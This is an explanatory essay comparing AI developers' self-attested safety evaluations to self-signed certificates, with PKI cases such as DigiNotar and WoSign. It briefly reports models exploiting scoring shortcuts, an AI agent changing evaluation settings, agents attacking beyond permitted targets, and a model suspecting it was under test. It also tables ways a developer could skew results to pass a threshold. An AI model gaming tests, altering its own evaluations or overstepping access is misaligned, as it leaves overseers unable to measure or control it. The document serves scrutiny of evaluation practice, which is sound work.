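# Self-attested and third-party-attested AI safety evaluations: what the self-signed certificate shows

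## Safety evaluations, certificates and attestation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, behaves badly, or has safeguards that work. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run these tests on their own models, publish the results, and use them to decide how much protection a model needs before release. Outsiders seldom have the means to repeat the tests.

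In cryptography, a self-signed certificate is guaranteed only by its author. It provides no assurance of its own validity dates, because the holder can always sign a new certificate with different dates. A developer's signed account of its own test results looks similar, but how similar it is depends on what goes into an evaluation and what a signature can prove.

### How an evaluation works

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks. In each one, the model has to break into a practice computer system with a security flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. The developer said in advance that if the model solved at least 50, it would treat the model as a serious hacking risk and add safeguards. The model solves 40, so the developer releases it without those safeguards.

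Security professionals call exercises of this kind capture-the-flag. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A threshold of 50% would therefore have given opposite answers within three months. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag set among the tests the company has since retired, because models now score too close to the maximum for the result to mean much.

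The score of 40 in the example depends on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself. During a test, a model works inside a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and retry logic around it. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), by OpenAI staff, explains that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a plainer one. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out the model's strongest performance, and part of that is money. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI concludes that such a score is only a lower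 bound on what the model can do. This is a problem for a test in which a low score is reassuring, because a developer can stay under 50 without faking anything if it puts little effort into elicitation.

Evaluators usually run the harness on a checkpoint, one of many copies of the model that the developer saves during training. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio ran biology tests on one checkpoint and on a second, "helpful-only" checkpoint that lacked the usual trained refusals. A score describes the checkpoint tested, and customers may get a different one.

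A threshold is the level of a capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The threshold in the example is a number, but the most important thresholds are described in words. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

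No test score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold worded like that. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical by combining benchmark results with expert-led tests, in which the model escaped a hardened browser's protections and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold can be harder. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one threshold, but that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

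OpenAI does set numbers for individual tests, which it calls indicative thresholds. For a test on spotting errors in laboratory procedures, it used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.44%. For a test on predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, it surveyed 14 outside experts, settled provisionally on 0.75, and said that setting any figure was difficult. A statement that a model "is below the threshold" therefore usually combines a measurement with a judgement, and a reader may trust one more than the other.

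Developers publish all this mainly in system cards, which describe a single model and come out when it is released, and risk reports, which cover the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and the safeguards and security around them. It gives an overall rating for each of four kinds of catastrophic risk, and rates the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic plans to publish these reports every three to six months, with some redactions, and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

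### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature uses a pair of related numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a document, the owner's software combines a short fingerprint of the document, called a hash, with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If somebody changes even one character of the document, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes.

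A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't establish whether the text is true or who that person is. A stranger can generate a key pair in a second and claim it belongs to a bank.

A certificate, a small signed file that ties a public key to a name, is meant to close that second gap. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it must at least identify its issuer and the party it describes, and include that party's public key, the period during which the certificate is valid, and the issuer's signature. The issuer is normally a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks and signs certificates for others. When a person visits a bank's website, the site sends its certificate to the browser, which comes with a list of CAs that its maker trusts. The browser uses the issuing CA's public key to check the signature, then checks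 that the name matches the site's address and that the current date falls within the validity period.

A visitor to a website is the relying party, who must decide whether to act on the site's certificate. AI evaluations also have relying parties, such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy or a regulator deciding whether to step in. They all have to act on a result that somebody else produced.

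A self-signed certificate has the same fields but no outside issuer. Its maker signs it with the private key that matches the public key it contains. According to NIST's *Self-signed certificate* entry, the signature protects the integrity of the information but does not guarantee its authenticity. A relying party can tell that nobody has tampered with the file since its maker signed it, but has only the maker's word that the name and dates are true, unless it received the file by a route it already trusts.

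### Attestation

People who test boilers, toys and medical devices already have a settled vocabulary for who vouches for what, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines attestation as issuing a statement "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The statement must be based on a decision made after reviewing the evidence. In the hacking example, the requirement might be that the model solves fewer than 50 of the 100 tasks. Running the tasks is testing. Someone then reviews whether the testing was adequate, decides that the model meets the requirement, and attests to this by issuing a statement. The attestation gives assurance, but ISO/IEC notes that it does not by itself create any legal guarantee.

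The standard classifies attestations by who makes them. An attestation by a product's provider is a declaration. An attestation by a third party, who must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user, is a certification. A second party, such as a buyer who tests goods on delivery, has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, so a government test is not necessarily third-party. The standard has no special term for a second party's attestation. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial.

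An evaluator is independent if it is free from another's control or authority. A consultant who checks a product on the provider's behalf and under its control is therefore still doing first-party work. AI companies use "third party" more loosely, for almost any evaluator whose name differs from their own. Many of those evaluators may meet the stricter definition, but the label alone is not evidence that they do.

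In these terms, a self-signed certificate corresponds to a declaration, and one from a CA corresponds to a certification. Despite its name, a self-signed certificate involves no certification in the ISO/IEC sense. System cards and risk reports are mostly declarations, but many of the results in them are bare scores, with no requirement for the model to meet. Here, "self-attestation" covers both cases, whether the developer states that its model met a requirement or only that a test gave a certain result.

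### Six questions about a result

Suppose an insurer has the developer's document, which gives a figure of 40 out of 100. The insurer would want to check six separate things. In each row of the table, one is wrong and the other five are in order.

| Question | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Who stated it? | The document carries the name of an outside laboratory. The developer's own staff ran the test and wrote the report, accurately in every other respect. |
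| Is it unchanged? | The developer published 40. The insurer's copy reads 30. |
| Was it obtained as described? | The report gives the model one attempt at each task. In fact it had five, and any success counted. |
| Is anything left out? | The run took place exactly as described. So did another, with a larger budget, in which the model solved 58. |
| Does the test measure what is claimed? | Thirty of the tasks had missing files, which nobody had noticed, and no hacker could have solved them. |
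| Does it still apply? | The developer tested a checkpoint from March, as the report states, and trained the model further before releasing it in June. |

A digital signature handles the top two rows well. If the insurer knows which public key is the developer's, it can tell that the laboratory did not sign the report, or that the 30 is not what the developer signed. The signature does not help with the other four rows, since a developer can put a valid signature on, for example, the score of a broken test.

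A signature does not show whether the author has changed a result before signing a new version. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 replaced Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days. Both companies listed the changes at the front of the document, which is good practice. But each list is the developer's own account, and a reader needs an earlier copy, or some public record of one, to check it.

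An evaluation report can give valid scores but misdescribe how the model was trained. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 said that the company had trained the model on only the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, when it had also used the public test puzzles. The scores remained valid because they came from a separate, semi-private set that was not in the training data. Anthropic found and corrected the error itself; a reader could hardly have detected it from the scores.

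Omissions are harder to see, because every sentence in the document may be true. On the laboratory-error test, Astra scored 48.44% when the questions it refused to answer were counted against it, and 63.46% when the score was adjusted for refusals. OpenAI published both scores, and both exceed the indicative threshold of 36.4%. If the threshold had been 55%, a card that gave only the lower score would have led readers to the wrong conclusion, even if everything in it was true.

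Evaluators are often unsure whether a test measures what its users think it measures, and results can overstate or understate a model's abilities. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring in some of its successes, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in through a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a new test set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model might also fail on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,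 gave GPT-5.5 a setting in which high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, though in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test.

A sound evaluation result can go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. An insurer still relying on the February report would have a genuine, unaltered document containing a rating that Anthropic no longer held.

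## Why a self-signed certificate cannot vouch for its own dates

The expiry date in a certificate is meant to stop people from relying on the certificate after it has gone stale. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, defines the validity period as the time during which the issuer promises to maintain information about the certificate's status. In a self-signed certificate, the issuer who makes that promise is also the holder whom the expiry date is supposed to limit.

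### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The holder of a self-signed certificate has the private key that signed it.
2. With that key, the holder can sign any contents, including any dates.
3. A relying party who has only the certificate can check only whether the signature fits.
4. So the dates tell the relying party no more than what the holder now chooses to say.

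The first premise is true by definition. The second holds because the signing process does not depend on what the contents mean, so a validity period of ten years is as easy to sign as one of ten days. The standard reserves a value, the last second of the year 9999, for certificates with no sensible expiry date, such as one that a manufacturer builds into a device for its whole life.

Most of the weight falls on the third premise. Let V stand for the signature check passing. If the holder settled on the expiry date a year ago and has kept to it, V is certain. If the holder made up a new date this morning and signed again, V is just as certain:

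P(V | old date) = P(V | new date) = 1

By Bayes' rule, a check that is equally likely to pass under both hypotheses does not change the odds between them. A relying party who thought the hypotheses equally likely before checking the signature should still think so afterwards.

Suppose a clinic runs a server with a self-signed certificate that expires on 1 March 2026. On 2 March, a supplier's computer connects to it for the first time. The computer accepts any certificate with a valid signature and dates that include the current day. Web browsers are stricter and warn users about self-signed certificates they haven't been set to trust. The table shows the result for five files the computer might receive.

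| File received on 2 March 2026 | Signature fits? | In date? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's original, valid until 1 March 2026 | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The original, after someone without the key changed 2026 to 2036 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| A new certificate from the clinic, valid from 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2036 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| A new certificate from the clinic, valid from 1 March 2025 to 1 March 2036 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
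| A stranger's certificate in the clinic's name, with the stranger's own key, valid until 1 March 2036 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

The renewed certificate in the third row passes the same check that the original passed until the day before, and the clinic gains ten years. An expiry date does not limit a holder who can postpone it whenever it arrives. The renewal may still be honest, since people routinely renew certificates. In the fourth row, the clinic has also set the start date back to 2025, so the supplier cannot tell that a shorter-lived certificate ever existed.

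Expiry dates also limit the damage if someone steals a private key. If a CA had signed the clinic's certificate, a thief who copied the clinic's key could use the certificate only until it expired, because extending it would require the CA's key. With a self-signed certificate, the stolen key is also the signing key, so the thief can extend the certificate.

The signature still proves that nobody has altered the contents since the signing, which is why the second file fails, and that the signer held the matching private key. But the signature on the stranger's certificate proves the same things. *Trust Anchor Management* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) notes that a signature provides integrity and authentication only if the relying party already trusts the public key used to check it. OpenSSL, a software library that many programs use to check certificates, by default does not check the signature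 on a self-signed certificate at the top of a chain. According to its manual, doing so "doesn't add any security".

### Two conditions that restore trust in the dates

The supplier can still come to trust the dates if it confirms them through a channel other than the certificate (an out-of-band check) when it first accepts the certificate. It must then store a hash of the whole certificate and compare every certificate it later receives with that hash.

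Suppose the supplier first connects in January. Its administrator calls the clinic on a number from their contract, and the clinic's administrator reads out the certificate's hash and its expiry date of 1 March. The supplier's computer stores the hash. If the clinic presents a renewed certificate on 2 March, the hash does not match, and the computer refuses it until somebody makes another call. If the clinic presents the old certificate instead, the hash matches, but the computer refuses it because it has expired. The clinic can still sign any certificate it likes, but it can no longer change the date the supplier acts on.

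Neither step works alone. A supplier that makes the call in January learns that the certificate expires on 1 March. If it stores nothing, its computer has only the new file to check in March, and that file passes. The administrator's check was sound, but it applied to a certificate the clinic has since replaced.

The computer could instead store the hash of the first certificate it receives, without anyone telephoning. This practice, known as trust on first use, lets it detect every later substitution. But if that first certificate came from the stranger in the last row of the table, the computer will keep accepting the stranger and reject the clinic.

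The hash also has to cover the dates. Some programs store only the public key, so they would detect the stranger but not the clinic's renewal, because the clinic can use the same key with new dates.

The stored list of trusted certificates also needs protection. In a mailing-list thread, *Misunderstanding openssl verify* (2021), Ken Goldman complained that he could edit a certificate's validity dates by hand and OpenSSL would still return "OK". Dukhovni (2021) replied that checking the self-signature would not help a user whose list was open to tampering. Anyone who can edit that list can insert a correctly signed certificate as easily as one with an invalid signature.

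Together, the two steps hold the clinic to its first answer, but they give the supplier no independent evidence that the answer was sensible.

### Why root certificates are not an exception

The web relies on self-signed certificates every day, which may seem to refute the argument. When a browser checks a bank's certificate, it follows a chain of signatures, often through intermediate CAs, to a root certificate that the CA at the top has signed for itself.

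But the root's key is a trust anchor, which means that the browser trusts it from the start, not because of that signature or one made with another key. Under the standard by Cooper and colleagues, software checking a chain should verify each certificate's signature, confirm that its dates include the present, make sure that the issuer has not revoked it, and match the issuer's name to the link above. If the trust anchor is supplied as a self-signed certificate, that certificate is not part of the chain, so these checks do not apply to it. The software needs only the CA's name, its public key and some technical details of the key, not the root's dates. According to the standard, relying parties trust this information because it reached them by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure".

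For a browser, that procedure is its maker's decision to include the CA. The maker then ships its own copy of the root with the browser, and that copy serves the same purpose as the supplier's stored hash. Reddy and Wallace describe the same pattern for trust anchor lists in general, which often depend on out-of-band methods to establish and maintain their trustworthiness.

Programs differ on whether they check a root's expiry date. OpenSSL does, while Android deliberately ignores it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, relied on this difference in 2020. Android versions older than 7.1.1 did not have its root on their lists of trusted roots. Phones running them could reach websites with its certificates only through an older root, which belonged to another company, IdenTrust, and was about to expire. *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates* (Aas and Gable, 2020)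 describes how IdenTrust agreed to sign Let's Encrypt's newer root with the old root's key, in a three-year certificate that would outlast the old root. The old phones would accept this certificate because they did not check the old root's expiry date. Let's Encrypt and IdenTrust first asked their auditors, and the organisations that maintain those lists, to review the plan.

### What a CA's signature is worth

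When a CA signs a certificate, the website's owner no longer controls the dates. To get ten more years, the clinic would have to ask a CA. How much this helps a relying party depends on what the CA checks before it signs. If the CA signs whatever its applicants send, the relying party is still depending on the applicants' word. The standard lets a CA either test whether an applicant holds the private key or accept the applicant's assertion that it does. Chokhani and Ford (1999) wrote that trust in a certificate should depend on, among other things, how the CA authenticates its applicants and on its procedures and security controls.

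The original argument also applies to the CA, which can sign any dates with its key. The browser can check only that the signature matches that key. Relying parties therefore need the CA to keep its key secure, which DigiNotar failed to do, and to use it honestly, which WoSign failed to do.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates were trusted by browsers worldwide. It also issued certificates for government services. In 2011, an intruder broke into its network and used its systems to sign false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the findings of the security company Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in.

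The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network with the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August, someone publicly posted a rogue certificate for Google's websites that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but considered this a very rough guide to the number of people affected.

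These certificates carried DigiNotar's real signature, so a browser that checked only the signature, name and dates would accept them. The investigators identified 531 of them but could not rule out more. The intruder had compromised all eight CA servers, which also held the logs. The investigators found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries did not show that nothing had happened. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware module that staff activated with smartcards, but it could produce almost no records of when they had done so.

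The investigators could not use the dates to find the remaining rogue certificates. They thought the CA software might be able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and validity dates as a genuine one, with only a different public key and key identifier. They concluded that certificates from the affected CAs could no longer be relied on, even those DigiNotar had issued properly. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, according to the sources listed in CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

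The intruder could carry out this attack by controlling the servers that used the private keys, without copying the keys. The "holder" in the first premise therefore has to include anyone who can sign with the key, with or without authorization.

### WoSign

WoSign, a Chinese CA, put false dates on certificates it issued to evade a ban on SHA-1. This old method of computing the hash in a signature was no longer secure, and industry rules banned CAs from issuing new certificates that used it from 1 January 2016. Browsers, including Firefox and Chrome, enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. But *WoSign and StartCom*, a report by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, points out that the CA chooses the start date and no cryptographic rule ties it to the moment of signing. A CA could therefore evade the ban in 2016 by writing a date from 2015.

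Mozilla became suspicious of 62 SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type by hand on working days, and the recorded times fell so regularly within office hours that the lunch break was visible. The times on the 62 suspect certificates were scattered across all 24 hours.

Six of the certificates also contained timestamps from public logs outside WoSign's control, and these were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with such timestamps in total, and the gap was no more than 51 hours in all the others. Then, in July 2016, a researcher experimenting with software from StartCom, an Israeli CA, obtained two new SHA-1 certificates that bore the same December date.

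WoSign bought StartCom in November 2015 without telling Mozilla, whose rules required disclosure. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a replacement from StartCom appeared in a public log with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade. Mozilla found it more plausible that StartCom had backdated the certificate than that Tyro had ordered it six months early from a company it had never used before. Payment companies that could not switch from SHA-1 in time could be granted an exception, but the process was public and the CA had to accept a mark against its next audit.

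WoSign at first conceded only the six certificates with outside timestamps and the two that the researcher had obtained. It blamed the six on delays and a software bug, and insisted that the rest were genuine. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group.

An audit had recorded an earlier problem with WoSign's dates. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists 1,132 SHA-1 certificates from early 2015 that ran past the end of 2016, longer than the industry rules recommended. An auditor could find those by reading the certificates, but a false start date looks like any other, and exposing WoSign's took outside timestamps and months of issuing records. The auditor also needed checking. Mozilla proposed to stop accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed other problems at WoSign.

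Mozilla's rules tolerated small amounts of backdating for technical compatibility, but not backdating to avoid a deadline. In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, Mozilla described the backdating as the most serious of WoSign's failures. It planned for Firefox to reject new certificates from both companies but still accept old ones, so as not to break existing websites. It proposed to tell new certificates from old by their start date, the field WoSign had falsified. Mozilla acknowledged this weakness and said that if anyone discovered more backdating by any means, it would immediately and permanently stop trusting all of both companies' roots.

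The WoSign certificates had false dates even though they were not self-signed. The root certificates in a browser are self-signed, but relying parties can use them safely because the browser's maker has decided which keys to trust and keeps its own copies. A self-signed certificate is weak because one party controls its dates and nobody else checks them. A certificate from a CA has the same weakness if nobody checks the CA.

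## How a developer can reissue an evaluation result

The holder of a self-signed certificate can reissue it by writing new dates and signing again. Similarly, a developer can reissue an evaluation result by running the test again, picking a different run or rewriting the report, so that the new result replaces the old one and looks equally valid. If the developer does this before publishing anything, readers see only one document and cannot tell that an earlier result existed.

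Suppose a model solves 52 of the 100 hacking tasks in the earlier test, where the threshold is 50, and the developer wants to release it without extra safeguards. The developer could bring the model under the threshold without making up a number, by changing any of the seven choices it controls in the table, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

| Choice | How it can produce a pass | An innocent reason for it |
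|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Test an earlier copy of the model, or one that refuses more often | The final copy is not ready until just before release |
| Harness | Remove the tool that lets the model keep notes between steps | A plain harness makes different companies' models comparable |
| Elicitation | Stop each attempt after a million tokens | The developer used the same limit last year |
| Runs | Run the test ten times and report the lowest score | Some of the other runs had technical faults |
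| Tests | Drop this test and report a different one | The test is old and no longer tells strong models apart |
| Threshold | Raise it from 50 to 60 | Experts now think 50 was too cautious |
| Report | Change the published score from 52 to 47 | Someone found a scoring error |

The developer could sign any of the resulting reports, and every signature would be valid.

Much of the evidence on how far such choices move a score comes from tests of general ability, where companies want a high score. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer looking for reassurance wants a low score and would make the opposite choices, but the size of the effect carries over.

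### Ten runs and one report

The effect of choosing which run to report is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a model solves 25% of tasks of a certain kind on average, and its developer counts a model as safe if it scores under 20% on a 100-task test. This model should not count as safe, but its score varies from run to run, just as 100 rolls of a four-sided die seldom give exactly 25 ones.

If every task is an independent trial with a 25% chance of success, the number of tasks solved, X, follows a binomial distribution. The probability of solving exactly k tasks is

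P(X = k) = C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k tasks the model solves. The model passes if it solves 19 or fewer. Adding up the terms from k = 0 to k = 19 gives 0.0995, so a single run wrongly clears the model about 10% of the time.

If the developer makes ten independent runs, the model fails all of them with probability (1 − 0.0995)^10, or about 0.35. At least one run passes the other 65% of the time, so a developer that publishes only the lowest score will publish a pass about 65% of the time.

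| Independent runs | Chance that the lowest score is a pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Running the test ten times does harm only if the developer withholds nine of the results. If the developer published the average of all ten, readers would have the equivalent of a 1,000-task test, and on the same assumptions the average would fall below 20% only about one time in 10,000.

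Hidden runs also make a pass weaker evidence. A weaker model that truly solves 15% of the tasks passes a single run 89% of the time. A pass from a single run is about nine times as likely from that model as from the stronger one, so it is fairly good evidence that the model is the weaker one. If the developer reports only the lowest of ten scores, the weaker model is almost certain to pass and the stronger model passes 65% of the time, so the ratio drops to about 1.5. With enough hidden runs, both models are sure to pass, and the reader learns as little from the pass as from the signature on a self-signed certificate.

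The 65% figure assumes that tasks within a run are independent, that the runs are independent of each other, and that the model has the same 25% chance of solving every task. In practice, a model will solve some tasks every time and others never. Suppose it always solves 15 of the 100 tasks, never solves 65, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20. Its average score is still 25, but to score 19 or less it must solve at most four of the 20 uncertain tasks. That happens in only 0.6% of runs, so the lowest of ten runs passes about 6% of the time. If the model did exactly the same thing in every run, repeating the test would not help the developer.

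Real runs can also vary more than the formula allows. For instance, a broken tool may cause many tasks in the same run to fail together. And a developer that changes the settings between runs is no longer depending on chance.

### Token budgets

A developer can directly lower the model's success rate by giving it fewer resources. In the example, cutting the rate from 25% to 15% would give the model an 89% chance of passing a single run, which is higher than its chance if the developer did ten runs and hid nine.

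The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a gain of up to 59% from a larger token budget on its simulated networks, and larger budgets also helped on other tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested leading models at a range of budgets on several kinds of task. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. But on a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

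A tight token budget also skews the result by cutting off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. A model tends to need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If a developer had promised new safeguards for any model that could do a full working day's hacking, the promise would have applied to these models when tested with the larger budget but not the smaller one.

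An evaluator can have good reasons to set a low cap. AISI used the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its earlier work because without it the models succeeded too often to calculate a time horizon. It disclosed that the cap, together with a simple harness, understated what the models could do. Such a capped score is useful for comparing models, and it misleads only when someone presents it as the most a model can do.

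Cost is a weaker excuse than it may seem. In work with Irregular, a security company, AISI found that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Further gains cost more at larger budgets, because each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. A developer has to stop raising the budget at some point, and it can always stop while the result is still favorable.

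### Harnesses

The harness can matter even more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out by trial and error, without instructions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 7.8% on it in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled in the company's own harness. One setting kept the reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, replied that official scores leave out such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

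From September, ARC Prize ran and published both versions, one with a standard harness and one with a "provider adapter" that includes the developer's own features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% only with the adapter, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

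Both scores are correct. ARC Prize treats one harness as a way to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the other as a way to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. A score becomes misleading when it is reported without its harness. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, paired a score from the adapter with one from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that TNW had published the comparison too.

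A test of dangerous abilities should answer the second question, because an attacker has no reason to stick to a neutral interface. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to use the strongest credible set-up for such tests, and calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It also found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction switched on, so one of the settings that raised the puzzle scores affects hacking scores too. A less scrupulous developer could use two genuine scores, advertising its model with the one from the best harness and reassuring a regulator with the one from the plainest.

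The system under test can also interfere. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that some of the company's agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. A result may therefore depend partly on choices that no person made.

### Checkpoints and private variants

The best-documented case of choosing among versions of a model comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In early 2025, the site let some companies enter several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

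The researchers could not see the scores of those variants, so they could not tell from the count how much Meta gained. To estimate the effect, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was well within the noise. A company that keeps the better of two results gains from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

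If scores vary at all by chance, the highest of several will on average be higher than a single score, and the lowest will be lower. Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no retractions.

On safety tests, a developer could exploit the same effect by testing several checkpoints and reporting the one that looks least capable. In guidelines published in 2024, METR instead asks evaluators with several versions of a model or harness to use the one that performs best. They should either run all the versions or explain why the ones they chose should perform best.

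Even without such selection, the tested version may differ from the released one. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded which versions outside testers received in 2025. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints of GPT-5 and then final launch candidates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK institute worked with an early snapshot. xAI said it released the same version that went through its last round of safety tests. Early access gives testers more time to find problems, and a developer can hardly wait for the final version before testing starts. But an early checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model, so a reader needs to know which version produced the score, even if the developer makes no later changes.

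### Tests left out and thresholds moved

Developers have no common list of tests that a reader could check for gaps. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that developers often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card that it had retired its capture-the-flag set, but other absences come without an explanation. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, which tests economically useful work rather than safety. The missing score does not prove that OpenAI ran the test and disliked the result, but a reader cannot tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and dropped the result.

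A developer can also add tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Turning a real failure into a test is sensible, and these figures may well reflect a real improvement. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided to publish the result, so an outsider has to trust OpenAI on all three.

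Moving the threshold requires no new run. If the developer in the worked example counted scores under 30% as safe instead of under 20%, the model that truly solves 25% would pass a single run about 85% of the time.

The large developers are free to do this. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical commentary, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds, judge their own compliance and can revise the rules whenever they like. OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. The clause is a public warning that the requirements could change, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has changed them.

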